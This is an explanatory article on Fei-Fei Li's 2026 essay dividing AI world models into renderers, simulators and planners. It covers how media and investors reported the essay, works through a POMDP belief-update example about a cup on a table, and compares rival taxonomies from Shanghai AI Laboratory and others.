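# Fei-Fei Li's June 2026 essay on world models and spatial intelligence

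## The essay, its author and its argument in outline

*A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* is an essay of about 2,100 words that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and her company, World Labs, published on 3 June 2026. A world model is an AI system that represents an environment and predicts how it looks or changes, especially when someone acts in it. Researchers use the name for video generators, physics software and the programs that steer robots, and they disagree about what else counts as one. Li proposes sorting these systems into three types by their output. Renderers produce pictures of a world, simulators produce a description of the world that people and programs can compute on, and planners produce decisions about what to do in it. She argues that simulators matter most and that the three types will eventually merge.

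Li published the essay under her own name in her Substack newsletter. It also appeared on the World Labs website, where the *Research & Insights* page credits it to the "World Labs team". Li writes in the first person and includes the team in the opening ("the World Labs team and I"). Two venture-capital firms with stakes in the company published excerpts. Andreessen Horowitz ran the opening pages, and Radical Ventures ran the case for simulation. The phrases "painted skin", which refers to text-to-video systems, and "trillion-scale opportunity" come from the headline that the Chinese outlet TMTPost gave its reprint.

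### Fei-Fei Li and World Labs

Li was born in Beijing in 1976 and moved to New Jersey at sixteen. She studied physics at Princeton and earned a doctorate in electrical engineering at the California Institute of Technology in 2005. She also ran her parents' dry-cleaning shop through college and half of graduate school, and was doing so remotely by the end (Fortune, 2025).

Her reputation rests on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that she began to build in 2007, when colleagues thought the scale impractical. Stanford HAI's profile *Fei-Fei Li* gives its size as 15 million images in 22,000 categories. From 2010 to 2017, Li's team ran a yearly contest in which programs competed to name the objects in pictures from a smaller version with a thousand categories. The contest did much to speed the rise of neural networks. Li counts ImageNet as one of three ingredients of modern AI, alongside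 neural-network algorithms and graphics processors. In her present argument, she again thinks that a shortage of the right data, this time three-dimensional data, is holding a field back.

She joined Stanford in 2009, directed its AI laboratory from 2013 to 2018, spent a sabbatical as a chief scientist at Google Cloud, and helped found the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). In early 2024 she started World Labs with Justin Johnson, Christoph Lassner and Ben Mildenhall. The company's first product, Marble, released in November 2025, generates three-dimensional environments from text, images or video. Li was chief executive when she wrote the June essay, which presents Marble as the company's first move into simulation, the function she ranks highest. The chipmaker AMD completed its purchase of World Labs that November and made Li its chief scientist, as 张 (2026) reported for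 Yicai in *用时46天，AMD正式收购李飞飞创办的World Labs*.

### What language models and video generators learn to predict

Li contrasts world models with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train a language model on one task, predicting the next token in a stretch of text, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. They compare each prediction with the token that came next, adjust the network slightly, and repeat the process across an enormous amount of text. To write, the trained model predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

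Text-to-video models mostly learn by a different method, diffusion. Developers take a captioned clip, add random noise to it, and train the network to predict either the noise or the clean clip from the noisy version and the caption. To make a new video, the network starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the user's caption. The right answer in training is always the footage itself, usually in compressed form. No label gives the distance to a wall or the weight of a cup, so the network learns about distance or weight only if doing so helps it reproduce the footage.

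Li's company released a newer model, Atlas, in September 2026. In remarks that 张 quotes, she says that Atlas predicts the next viewpoint from two-dimensional images, much as a language model predicts the next token from text.

### The November 2025 essay

The June essay builds on *From Words to Worlds*, which Li published on 10 November 2025 to argue that spatial intelligence is the next frontier for AI. In an August 2026 interview with Stanford HAI, *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge*, she defined it as "the ability to perceive, reason about, and act in three-dimensional space". People use it when they park a car by imagining the remaining gap, catch a set of keys, or pour coffee without looking at the mug.

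In November, Li based her case partly on evolution. Animals sensed and moved long before any of them had language, and she cites a common conjecture among scientists that this loop of perception and action drove the growth of intelligence. She also points to Eratosthenes, who worked out the Earth's circumference from shadows, and to Watson and Crick, who found the structure of DNA by building models out of metal plates and wire. Text alone, she argues, could not have captured what they did. She calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" because they lack this kind of contact with the world. As of late 2025, she wrote, the leading models that handle images as well as text seldom beat chance at estimating distance, orientation or size, and could not navigate mazes. Generated videos often lost coherence after a few seconds.

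Her remedy was the world model, which she defined by three capabilities. It must be generative, able to produce worlds whose look, geometry and physics stay consistent. It must be multimodal, so a user can prompt it with text, images, video, depth maps, gestures or actions. It must also be interactive, so that when given an action, it outputs the next state of the world.

Li acknowledged that nobody had found a training task for world models as simple as next-token prediction. Images and videos were plentiful but two-dimensional, and researchers still needed better ways to extract spatial information from them. Existing networks also split their input into one- or two-dimensional sequences, which in her view makes even counting the chairs in a short video needlessly hard. She expected creative tools to come first, robots in the medium term, and the largest effects on science, medicine and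 education later. Marble was then an early prototype, and The Decoder's article *The scientist who taught AI to see now wants it to understand space* noted that it had many of the same problems as rival systems in keeping a scene the same over time.

The November essay describes what a finished world model should be able to do. The June essay covers the partial systems that companies and laboratories were already building, and what each is for. Two of the classes in the June essay already appear in the November one. There, Li wanted a world model to output an explicit state of the world for many uses, the job she later gave to simulators. She also thought it conceivable that a model with a goal would predict the next action, which is planning.

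### A cup on a table

The June classification depends on four words from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and reward. Li's running example of a cup on a table illustrates all four.

An agent is anything that acts, such as a person, a robot or a piece of software. Suppose it is a robot at the table. The state is a complete description of the scene at one moment, including the cup's position, shape, material, weight and speed. (Li says she does not mean the chemist's states of solid, liquid and gas.) The robot never has this complete description, only an observation, which is a partial view such as a camera image from one side. The handle may be hidden in that image, and the weight does not show. An action is what the robot does in response. If it pushes the cup, the cup slides or tips over, which changes the state. The camera then captures a new image,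 and the robot chooses its next action.

Specialists call the formal version of this loop a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.

### The argument in six steps

Li starts by sorting, goes on to rank what she has sorted, and finishes with a forecast.

1. "World model" names several different things. Researchers in computer vision, robotics, reinforcement learning and generative AI all say that they are building world models, and each group means something else. Li gives three examples that share the label: a video model whose flames look gorgeous but are physically impossible, a language model that improvises a playable game, and a physics engine (software that computes motion from physical laws) that simulates combustion faithfully. She compares the confusion to the ancient Greek dispute over whether the world was made of fire, water or atoms, in which "world" stood for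 whatever a given thinker needed to reason about.

2. These different things are outputs of one loop. Li traces the phrase to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that minds reason by running "small-scale models" of reality, and she dates its arrival in neural-network research to the late 1980s and early 1990s. Its technical meaning, she argues, comes from the loop of agent, action, state and observation. Each system that now carries the name produces one piece of that loop, so the way to tell the systems apart is to look at which piece comes out.

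3. Sorted by output, they fall into renderers, simulators and planners. A renderer outputs observations, in the form of pixels for human eyes, and its makers aim above all for visual quality. Li's examples include Google's Genie 3 and World Labs' own RTFM, which generate video frames in real time as a user interacts with them. The buildings in a generated drone shot can look perfect from the air, she notes, and still come apart for anyone who tries to drive between them. A simulator outputs state: geometry, physics and dynamics that hold up under inspection. Architects and game developers need that accuracy, and so do robot controllers and self-driving software, which can practise in a simulator what would be too dangerous or expensive to try on a road. A planner takes an observation and a goal and outputs actions. Li places here the vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera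 images and a written instruction into robot movements.

4. Simulation is the most consequential of the three, although it gets the least public attention. Renderers are the most mature commercially, but developers optimise them for plausible looks, and Li would not trust their output to design a building or train a robot. Planners are the least mature. Almost all the impressive robot demonstrations of the previous two years, she writes, took place in tightly constrained laboratories, with few kinds of object and short tasks. Simulation is the bridge between them because of what one can derive from state. From a faithful description of the cup, a program can work out how the cup looks from any side and also what a push will do to it. A model that has mastered only rendering or only planning, Li writes, "cannot do either". She locates the hardest open problems here as well. Three-dimensional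 data with physical annotations is orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video. Things still behave differently in simulation and in reality, a difference that roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. AI-generated geometry can look correct while its surfaces pass through one another or its scale is wrong, and simulating solids, fluids and cloth together remains very expensive.

5. All three functions rest on the same knowledge, and they are already merging. A model that truly understands how the cup sits on the table, Li argues, should be able to draw it from any angle, simulate what happens when something pushes it, and plan how a hand could pick it up. She points to robotics laboratories that have used a pretrained video model as the base for a system that predicts the future and the robot's actions together, though she describes this as a demonstration "at least conceptually". Her other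 example is Marble. It outputs Gaussian splats, which store a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs for viewing, together with collision meshes, the surfaces that a physics engine uses to work out contact. She also sees all three classes becoming more interactive: renderers now respond to a user's actions, for instance, and simulated worlds are getting easier to edit.

6. The endpoint is a unified world model. Li means one foundation model (a large, general-purpose network) that can render photorealistic views, produce physically accurate structure and plan sequences of actions, and that switches between these outputs according to what the person or program using it needs. She names two obstacles. Renderers have an abundance of internet video to learn from, while simulators and planners are short of 3D assets and recorded robot demonstrations. Optimising for beauty can also cost the precision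 that a robot needs. Reconciling these demands in one architecture is, for Li, "the defining open problem in world model research today", and it is the problem that World Labs took on as it developed Marble further. She regards the underlying bet as an old one, which researchers have been making since the late 1980s: that an agent with a rich enough model of the world needs nothing else in order to see worlds, build them and act in them.

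## What Li wrote and what the headlines said

TMTPost (钛媒体), a Chinese technology and business outlet, put its version of Li's essay online on the afternoon of 4 June 2026. *李飞飞万字长文刷屏* begins with an introduction by TMTPost, followed by the lightly edited essay in Chinese and English. The headline translates roughly as "Fei-Fei Li's ten-thousand-character essay is flooding the feeds; viral text-to-video is only 'painted skin'; the real trillion-scale opportunity is here." The word for opportunity, *fengkou*, literally means a spot where the wind blows through, and investors use it for a market about to take off. "Ten thousand characters" is a stock label for a long read, and it overstates the length of this essay, which is 2,100 words in English.

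### The ghost story behind "painted skin"

*Huapi*, "painted skin", is a story in Pu Songling's collection *Strange Tales from a Chinese Studio*. Wang, a scholar, meets a homeless girl, takes her in and begins an affair with her. A Taoist priest warns him that an evil spirit has hold of him. Wang dismisses the warning until he looks through a window and sees a green-faced monster with teeth like a saw. The girl's pretty face was a mask of human skin with the features painted on. The demon later tears out Wang's heart. The priest beheads the demon and rolls up the skin, and Wang's wife brings her husband back to life. Chinese speakers use *huapi* for anything wicked behind a human face, and more recently for quack herbal cures and fake mobile phones.

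The image partly fits Li's description of a renderer. She writes that a renderer "produces what a viewer would see, not what is", and her drone shot of a city looks good but has nothing sound beneath the surface. But *huapi* is also an accusation of deception, since the demon wears the skin to deceive a man, who then dies. Li accuses nobody of deception, and she counts World Labs' own RTFM among the renderers, so the insult would apply to her company too.

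The phrase appears in the headline and in TMTPost's introduction, where a subheading describes the renderer as a visual magician who can only paint skins. It does not appear in Li's essay, but a reader could easily think it is hers because the headline names the essay and then gives the phrase after a colon.

### TMTPost's introduction beside the essay

TMTPost got the structure of the argument right. Its introduction derives the three classes from Li's loop and reports her reason for putting simulators in the middle and her doubts about robot demonstrations. Someone who read only this introduction would know the three classes and which one Li ranks first. The introduction differs from Li's essay mostly in how strongly it states her claims, and in one case it puts a problem in a different place.

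| Subject | Li's essay | TMTPost's introduction, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| The term "world model" | "one of the most important and most overloaded terms in AI" | the most overused and most overloaded term in AI |
| Renderers and 3D structure | "no explicit understanding" | they do not understand it |
| The limits of renderers | "that ceiling matters" | extremely fatal |
| The trillion dollars | NVIDIA's estimate for its Omniverse platform | a trillion-scale industrial market for simulators |
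| The sim-to-real gap | a problem for simulators | a problem for planners |
| Robots in kitchens, warehouses and operating rooms | the gap "remains vast" | they will arrive once planners break through |

TMTPost printed the first of these as a block quotation from Li, but its own translation further down the page keeps both "one of" and "most important".

TMTPost's version omits the word "explicit", which changes Li's claim. A model has an explicit understanding of three-dimensional structure if it stores that structure in a form someone can read off, such as coordinates or a mesh. A video generator without such a record might still hold information about depth and shape, spread through the numbers inside the network. Li's sentence leaves open that possibility, which researchers can test, while TMTPost's version rules it out.

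"Fatal" is also stronger than what Li wrote. In the text on the World Labs website, her remark about the ceiling comes straight after "The technology is real, and the markets are real." She regards renderers as successful but limited for particular jobs, such as designing a building or training a robot. TMTPost named the same two jobs, and a few paragraphs later it said that renderers are the most commercially mature of the three and that image and video tools are booming. But the first of its three "signals" for investors is a warning not to be dazzled by flashy AI video. TMTPost called this a clear hidden message of the essay, which nearly concedes that the warning is an interpretation.

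The trillion-dollar figure in the headline comes from NVIDIA's estimate of the market for Omniverse, its platform for industrial simulation. Li writes that Omniverse targets "what the company estimates as more than a trillion dollars of addressable market", meaning all the spending that the product could in principle compete for. She ties the estimate to factories, warehouses, supply chains and digital twins (working computer replicas of physical sites). TMTPost left out who had made the estimate. It also added self-driving tests, architectural visualisation, engineering and drug research to the market, although Li lists those in a separate sentence about fields that depend on simulation. Li makes no trillion-dollar forecast for spatial intelligence, and in her own voice she calls the industries around rendering, simulation and planning "multi-billion-dollar".

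TMTPost's introduction probably misleads investors most about the difficulties of simulation. Li places the field's hardest open problems, including scarce 3D data and the sim-to-real gap, in simulation. The introduction keeps the trillion-scale market for simulators but mentions a data shortage and the sim-to-real gap only as obstacles for planners. Readers could correct this by reading the essay, but the introduction directly addresses technology professionals and investors, and its "signals" are the part they would be most likely to act on.

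TMTPost's optimism had some basis in Li's earlier remarks. Its chair, Jany Hejuan Zhao, had interviewed Li at the end of 2025, and TMTPost's *"I believe in humanity, not AI," Fei-Fei Li Tells NextFin Founder* (2025) reported Li's prediction that applications of spatial intelligence would explode within one to two years. That forecast was bullish, but it was about timing and included no sum of money.

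### Other Chinese versions

The claim that the essay was flooding the feeds has some support. Between mid-morning and late afternoon on 4 June, at least three other Chinese outlets published full translations, each with its own angle.

DeepTech深科技's *李飞飞最新长文* (2026) came first and had the most sober headline, which said the field needs a taxonomy because video generators, robots and NVIDIA all claim the name "world model". Its editors described the simulator as a badly underrated hub. Z Finance's *李飞飞最新万字长文* (2026) criticised "concept inflation" but said in its headline that AI was reaching its "unified world model" moment. Li forecasts such a model but says its central problem is still open. The third, 智东西 (Zhidongxi)'s *李飞飞看不下去了！亲自下场“辟谣”世界模型* (2026), dramatised the essay with a headline in which Li can't stand it any longer and steps in personally to refute rumours about world models.

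All three translators kept "explicit" and the attribution of the trillion-dollar estimate to NVIDIA. They also all translated "overloaded" as *lanyong*, which means misused or abused. An overloaded term carries too many meanings, which need not be anyone's fault. Li's comparison with the Greeks, who each meant something different by "world", describes that kind of confusion. "Abused" suggests that someone has been using the word improperly, a reading that could easily lead to Zhidongxi's headline about rumours.

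Sums of money also grew in translation elsewhere. Zhidongxi rendered Li's "multi-billion-dollar industries" as industries on the scale of a hundred billion, without giving a currency. *李飞飞长文拆解世界模型实现路径* (贾, 2026), an abridged version for the Shanghai outlet The Paper that the science news site ScienceNet reprinted on 5 June, put them at the ten-billion-dollar level.

The Paper's version has a bigger problem, because it includes sentences Li did not write. A line above the text credits the content to Li and the World Labs team, "slightly abridged", so anyone who quotes her from this version may be quoting the newspaper. The Paper added that predicting the next word has been the central story of AI for nearly a decade, and that the limits of language are not the limits of the world. The second addition is apparently a play on Wittgenstein, but Li quotes a different line of his at the top of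 her Substack version. TMTPost kept its introduction separate from the translation. Like TMTPost, 贾 also dropped "explicit", which implies that renderers have no grasp of 3D structure at all, and presented NVIDIA's estimate as fact.

TMTPost (钛媒体) has continued to cover the theme. On 4 October, the contributor account behind the June page published *李飞飞不等了* ("Fei-Fei Li isn't waiting any longer"), with a standfirst that complains people have overused the term "world model". On 5 December, a different contributor published *“AI教母”李飞飞再泼冷水*. Its headline describes Li, the "godmother of AI", as pouring cold water again and declaring that language models alone will never produce a real robot.

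### Investors' excerpts, Bloomberg and the Associated Press

In English, the essay circulated partly through investors in Li's company. Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) ended its excerpt at the loop, just before Li defines the three functions, so the excerpt included her complaint about the term but not her case for simulators. It came with a general legal notice about the firm's investments that did not list World Labs among them.

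Radical Ventures was more open about its ties to World Labs, introducing its excerpt from the essay by identifying the company as part of its portfolio and Li as its "Scientific Partner". It chose the passages most relevant to investors, including the one with NVIDIA's trillion figure, which it still attributed to NVIDIA. Its one-sentence summary of renderers included the word "explicit". AMD's purchase of World Labs, announced in late September, was worth about $8.2 billion in stock, according to 虎嗅's *AI 教母李飞飞深度访谈* (2026). Neither excerpt counts as an outside endorsement, since the firms promoting the essay had a large financial stake in Li's work.

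Li made the same argument in public the day before the essay appeared. On 2 June the journalist Emily Chang interviewed her on stage at a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco, and Bloomberg posted the interview as Bloomberg Live's *World Labs' Fei-Fei Li on Creating Large World Models* (2026). In a clip that a16z transcribed, Li describes the renderer and the planner, then calls the simulator "the linchpin of the three". She says a simulator could become either of the others, and "that's what World Labs is working on." The essay also uses "linchpin", in the heading of its section on simulation, but there Li makes the general case at length before she brings in Marble. On stage, she mentioned her company's work within a few sentences of the ranking, which makes it easier to see that she was ranking first what her company had set out to build.

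She sounded more cautious in a second Bloomberg interview, for the programme *The Circuit*. 小小 (2026) published a Chinese transcript of it, *AI越来越强，人却越来越怕*, on 21 August. Li explained the three functions again, using OpenAI's Sora as her example of a renderer. The interviewer asked whether world models were now where chatbots had been in 2019, before anyone had solved the problem. She agreed that this was a reasonable description and said the field was much earlier in its development than language models. She also said that she saw building world models as the next chapter, not as a stand against language models. Both remarks fit poorly with the headlines about a "unified world model" moment and cold water.

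The essay reached a general English-speaking audience on 24 June, through the Associated Press' *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026). The story quotes Li accurately and sets out her three classes, alongside a narrower definition from Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta. But it leaves out her main claim, that simulators are the most important of the three. Its account of her essay ends with planners and her line about the industry's race to build a robot that can plan. In the essay, that line comes at the end of a paragraph about how far planners still have to go.

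### How much of this was assessment

Most of the Chinese coverage translated the essay and added a few paragraphs of introduction, and the Associated Press used it as background for a story about start-ups and their investors. None of these pieces quotes an outside researcher on whether Li's classification works or whether simulators deserve first place.

DeepTech gave the clearest editorial judgement, in only a few sentences. Its editors said the essay was "of course" also a product manifesto for World Labs, since Marble already combines two of the three functions. They set aside whether anyone can build the unified model, but thought the three-way division might help reduce some of the noise around the term. That verdict seems fair, since a classification can be useful even if the forecast attached to it turns out wrong. The other introductions don't separate the two.

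In the Associated Press story, the venture capitalist Steve Jang doubts something close to that forecast. He expects many types of model built on different designs, not "one large, dense model to rule them all". The story does not present this as a reply to Li. Jang's firm, Kindred Ventures, has invested in several world-model companies, including the game-world start-up Overworld.

A copy of the World Labs essay's Substack page, made soon after publication, shows 399 likes, 46 comments and 89 shares within Substack. A link on the programmers' forum Hacker News had drawn no comments. One Substack writer praised the taxonomy but questioned its premise, arguing that video generators continue a sequence without any internal representation of the scene, and that AI may not need a model of the world.

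By September, an open course from Datawhale, a Chinese learning community, was teaching Li's three types as the way to understand the term "world model". On 10 September, *世界模型到底是什么？* (2026), from the AI news outlet Synced (机器之心), reported that the field still had no agreed meaning for the term. It set out an alternative scheme from the researcher Zhu Jun's team, which, like Li's, has its own model to promote. The scheme starts from three abilities (understanding, imagination and action) and divides progress into five levels. Existing systems have touched the first three. Zhu's scheme grades systems by how far they have advanced, whereas Li's sorts them by what they produce.

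One reader of the Andreessen Horowitz excerpt attributed the appeal of Li's version to the loop. The reader commented that each research community had come to see its own work in the term "world model", and that deriving all three functions from a single diagram "turns a buzzword fight into an actual taxonomy".

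## The loop of action, state and observation behind the division

Li derives all three functions from one diagram, in which an agent acts, the state of the world changes, and the agent receives a new observation. Her division has a principled basis if the diagram describes today's systems well, but is more of a convenient grouping if it describes only some of them. The mathematical version of the loop, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), is precise enough to check against those systems.

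### What a POMDP contains

The classic account for AI researchers comes from Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. They imagine a robot that has to find its way around an office building. It has a map, but it sometimes overshoots when it turns, and sometimes a corridor looks to it like a corner. They describe such a problem with six ingredients:

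- S is the set of possible states of the world. In a simple version of Li's example, one state is "the cup is at the edge of the table".
- A is the set of actions open to the agent, such as pushing the cup.
- T(s′ | s, a) is the transition function. It gives the probability that the world ends up in state s′ if it was in state s and the agent took action a.
- R(s, a) is the reward, a number that scores taking action a in state s.
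- Ω is the set of possible observations, such as a camera image or a sound.
- O(o | s′) is the observation function. It gives the probability that the agent receives observation o once the world is in state s′.

Kaelbling and colleagues also let O depend on the action just taken, but the shorter form is enough for the cup.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so earlier history doesn't help predict it. This is why Li needs the state to be a complete description. If it left out the cup's speed, the past would still matter, because one could work out the speed from where the cup was a moment ago.

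"Partially observable" means that the agent never receives the state itself. A robot that reacted only to its latest image would act the same way in all corridors that looked alike. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore divide the agent into two parts. A state estimator maintains a belief, which assigns a probability to each possible state, and a policy selects an action based on that belief. If computed correctly, the belief contains all the information that past actions and observations provide about the present state.

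### A push and a crash

The estimator works in two steps. It predicts what the action will do, then corrects the prediction in light of what the agent observes. If b is the old belief and b′ the new one, the rule is:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum on the right is the prediction. It adds up the chances of getting to s′ from each state the world might have been in. O then weights the result by how well s′ would explain the observation. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the last step is to divide each result by the total to make the probabilities add up to one.

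Suppose something blocks the robot's camera and it cannot see the cup. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to the centre of the table and 0.2 to the edge. A push moves a cup from the centre to the edge with probability 0.7, and knocks a cup at the edge onto the floor with probability 0.9. Otherwise the cup stays where it is. The robot pushes, and the estimator predicts:

- centre: 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24
- edge: 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58
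- floor: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

Then the robot's microphone picks up a crash. The probability of hearing a crash is 0.9 if the cup has fallen and 0.01 if it has not. Multiplying each predicted probability by the matching one of these gives 0.0024, 0.0058 and 0.162, which add up to about 0.17. Dividing 0.162 by that total gives a probability of about 0.95 for "floor".

| Position of the cup | Before the push | Predicted after the push | If the robot hears a crash | If it hears nothing |
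|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.014 | 0.286 |
| Edge | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.034 | 0.692 |
| Floor | 0 | 0.18 | 0.952 | 0.022 |

The robot has still not seen the cup. Hearing nothing would also have been informative, since it would have meant that the cup had very probably not fallen. Kaelbling and colleagues give a similar example, in which a robot drives forward, crashes, and learns from the crash that it is in a dead end. They point out that actions in a POMDP generally both change the world and provide information.

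Choosing a policy also requires a reward. Suppose the robot's job is to move the cup within reach of someone sitting at the edge of the table. It scores 1 if the cup ends up at the edge, 0 if it stays in the centre and −10 if it lands on the floor. Pushing blind has an expected score of 0.58 − 1.8 = −1.22, while leaving the cup alone scores 0.2. A robot that acted only on the most likely state, with the cup in the centre, would push anyway, because it would ignore the chance of knocking a cup off the edge. If the robot could first clear its view without losing any points, it would push only a cup in the centre, and its expected score would rise to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76. The best first move is therefore to look, even though looking does not move the cup. Kaelbling and colleagues want the belief to be a full set of probabilities instead of a single best guess because an agent has to take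 account of its own uncertainty to know when it should find out more.

### How well the three functions fit

Li does not write out the equations, but *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, published in July 2026 by a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, does. It matches the simulator to the transition function T, the renderer to the observation function O, and the planner to the choice of action. In the cup example, the simulator would give the probability that a push moves the cup, the renderer the probability of hearing a crash, and the planner the decision to look first. This mapping fits some of the systems on Li's list much better than others.

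Renderers fit this loop worst. O takes a state and returns an observation, as the graphics engine in a conventional video game does when it draws a scene from a stored description. A plain text-to-video model, Li's first example of a renderer, has no explicit state. It also takes no actions as input, since the user types a prompt and receives a finished clip.

This also limits a comparison in Li's essay on the World Labs website. She calls the planner "in many ways, the inverse of the renderer", because a renderer turns actions into observations and a planner turns observations into actions. That is true of interactive renderers such as Genie 3 and RTFM, but not of her example of a cinematic drone shot. The Shanghai team separates the two kinds of system and says that not all video generators like Sora are world models in the strict sense, which concerns decisions. *World Models*, a survey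 of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), is stricter. It lists three properties that distinguish a world model from other predictive models: it responds to actions, it can run forward for many steps, and someone uses its predictions to make decisions. A plain text-to-video model lacks the first property.

Even an interactive renderer does not compute O. It produces the next frame from earlier frames and the user's latest input, without being given a state. In the belief update's terms, it estimates how likely each observation is, given the history and the action. For the cup, that is the total of 0.17, the chance of hearing a crash after a blind push. Calculating it properly requires summing over all the places where the cup might be, so the total does not show where the cup is. This makes Li's complaint about renderers precise, because a system could predict every observation correctly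 and never output the state that she wants people and programs to compute on. But a system that predicted correctly across many situations would need internal equivalents of T, O and the belief, which counts somewhat in the renderers' favour.

A physics engine fits T well because it takes a state and a force and returns the next state. Marble produces a scene, and a separate physics engine then has to make things move. The Shanghai team warns against mistaking Marble's collision meshes for a learned model of physical dynamics. When Marble turns a photograph into a scene, it is closer to the state estimator, which also works from observations to a state. Li's three functions include no estimator. Because she sorts by output, Marble and the physics engine both count as simulators, although Marble works out what is there and the engine computes what happens next. *Physical AI* (2026), a book-length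 survey published in October by the same Shanghai laboratory, makes a related point: a physics engine advances a state that someone has supplied, and it need not be able to infer that state from observations.

Planners fit fairly well, with a goal taking the place of the reward. The main difference is that Li's planner receives "an observation and a goal", whereas a POMDP policy receives a belief, which summarizes everything the agent has observed so far. A planner without memory has the same trouble as the robot in the look-alike corridors. The Shanghai team also places the choice of action outside the world model. In *Physical AI*, the model predicts the consequences of actions and the agent chooses which to take, so it is debatable whether a planner is a world model at all.

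*Reduced-Order Models* (2026), a paper on world models for mission-critical physical systems, identifies a different gap, which is that none of Li's three categories covers a model's ability to detect that it is wrong. The paper classifies models by what they can guarantee instead of what they output, and describes a mission-critical world model as a simulator combined with a planner. The loop answers part of this objection, because a belief records uncertainty about the state. After the crash, the robot still assigns about a 5 per cent chance to the cup being on the table. But the update takes T and O as given. If someone has waxed the table and cups now slide much further, the same arithmetic will produce a confident wrong answer. Kaelbling and colleagues say that they assume a complete and correct model of how the world behaves. The objection therefore applies to the textbook loop as well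 as to Li, and it matters more for learned models, which nobody can assume to be correct. *Reduced-Order Models* argues that Li's categories omit verification because the systems she describes lack it, not because she overlooked it.

### Where the term came from

Li writes that Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning has used a version of the loop for decades, and that the original definition of "world model" belongs to the POMDP tradition. This is roughly right, though the details are more complicated.

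The textbook's main diagram, in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, shows the agent sending an action to the environment and getting back a reward and a state. It has no separate observation because the chapter covers the fully observed problem, the MDP. The textbook leaves the problem of building a state from incomplete observations until the end. In *Partial Observability*, a set of lecture slides, Sutton and Barto form a partially observable MDP (POMDP) by adding a set of observations and an observation function to an MDP. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2012), a chapter written for a reinforcement-learning handbook, has a diagram much closer to Li's description, in which the state stays inside the environment and the agent receives an observation and a reward.

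Li's division depends on the partially observable version of the loop. In the textbook's diagram, the agent sees the state itself, so a system that output what the agent sees would also output the state, and Li could not tell renderers from simulators.

Kenneth Craik's "small-scale models" of 1943 are a source more for the idea of a world model than for the phrase. Kaelbling and colleagues took the mathematics from operations research, the study of how to run complex systems efficiently, where work on such problems goes back to the 1960s.

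Li correctly dates the arrival of world models in neural networks to the late 1980s and early 1990s. Zidan and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with an early version, in which he added a module named the world model to a control system and trained it to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. Inputs are observations, so sorting strictly by output puts this early world model with the renderers, although nobody designed it to produce output for people to look at.

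At about the same time, Richard Sutton (of Sutton and Barto) developed Dyna, which Li does not mention. A Dyna agent takes a real step and records the state and reward that follow. It then uses these records as a model to rehearse many imagined steps before taking the next real one. In a standard demonstration with a small maze, an agent with no rehearsal needed about 25 attempts to find a near-optimal route, while one that rehearsed 50 imagined steps for every real step needed about three. Dyna's model predicts states, so it is a simulator if models are classified by their output. Around 1990, then, two programs built for the same loop had internal models that predicted different parts of it, so the ambiguity that Li complains about already existed.

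David Ha and Schmidhuber revived the idea for modern deep learning in 2018. According to Zidan and colleagues, the 2018 system compressed each 64-by-64-pixel video frame into 32 numbers. A second network predicted how those numbers would change after each action, and a controller chose the actions. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller in an environment simulated by the model, then transferred it to the real task. The system could also turn the 32 numbers back into a picture, so on a small scale it could already draw, predict and act, eight years before Li named a model with all three abilities as the field's endpoint. But its state was a short list of numbers without any explicit geometry, and each version learned a single task. Ha and Schmidhuber also warned that a network trained only to reproduce images may keep visual detail irrelevant to the task and lose features that matter.

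### Sorting by output or by design

In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Shanghai team calls Li's essay the most influential recent attempt to clarify the term, but objects that she classifies a model's outputs, which the team calls decodings, instead of the internal representation that produces them. A single representation could produce pixels, a list of object positions or a proposed action, depending on the request. Li's categories leave open what that representation is and how to build it.

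Li partly anticipates this objection. She calls her categories "three projections of a single underlying understanding", which is close to the Shanghai team's own premise. But she and the team disagree about what a classification is for. The team defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world changes, built with limited computing power, and regards generating video and running simulations as by-products of good compression. Researchers who share this view think a list of outputs leaves out the hard part, which is the compression itself.

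The team's remedy is to keep Li's functions as one axis and add architecture as another. An observation-level model predicts pixels or video directly. A latent-space model compresses its input into abstract numbers and predicts how those change. A structured model represents geometry, objects and their relations explicitly. One system can have several labels on either axis. The team's examples include Dreamer, an agent that learns by practising in futures it has predicted, and the JEPA family, which predicts abstract representations instead of pixels.

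| System | Function | Architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Sora | Renderer | Observation-level |
| Genie 3 | Renderer that responds to actions | Observation-level, extending towards 3D |
| JEPA family | Simulator | Latent-space |
| Dreamer | Simulator combined with a trained policy | Latent-space |
| Marble | Renderer and simulator | Structured 3D |

The team does not give world action models their own category, because developers can build them on any of the three architectures. NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 spans several categories, since it can render, simulate or choose actions depending on its mode.

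The second axis shows a problem that is hard to see in Li's scheme. JEPA models and Marble both count as simulators here, but their outputs have little in common. An architect can open one of Marble's meshes and measure a doorway, but a person can't interpret the numbers that a JEPA model predicts. Li requires that both people and programs be able to compute on a simulator's output, which seems to exclude JEPA. The Shanghai team includes it by treating a simulator as anything that predicts how states change, whatever form the states take. That definition matches T in the POMDP but is broader than Li's. The difference matters for her claim that simulators are the most consequential of the three, because reasons for predicting consequences are not necessarily reasons for using explicit geometry.

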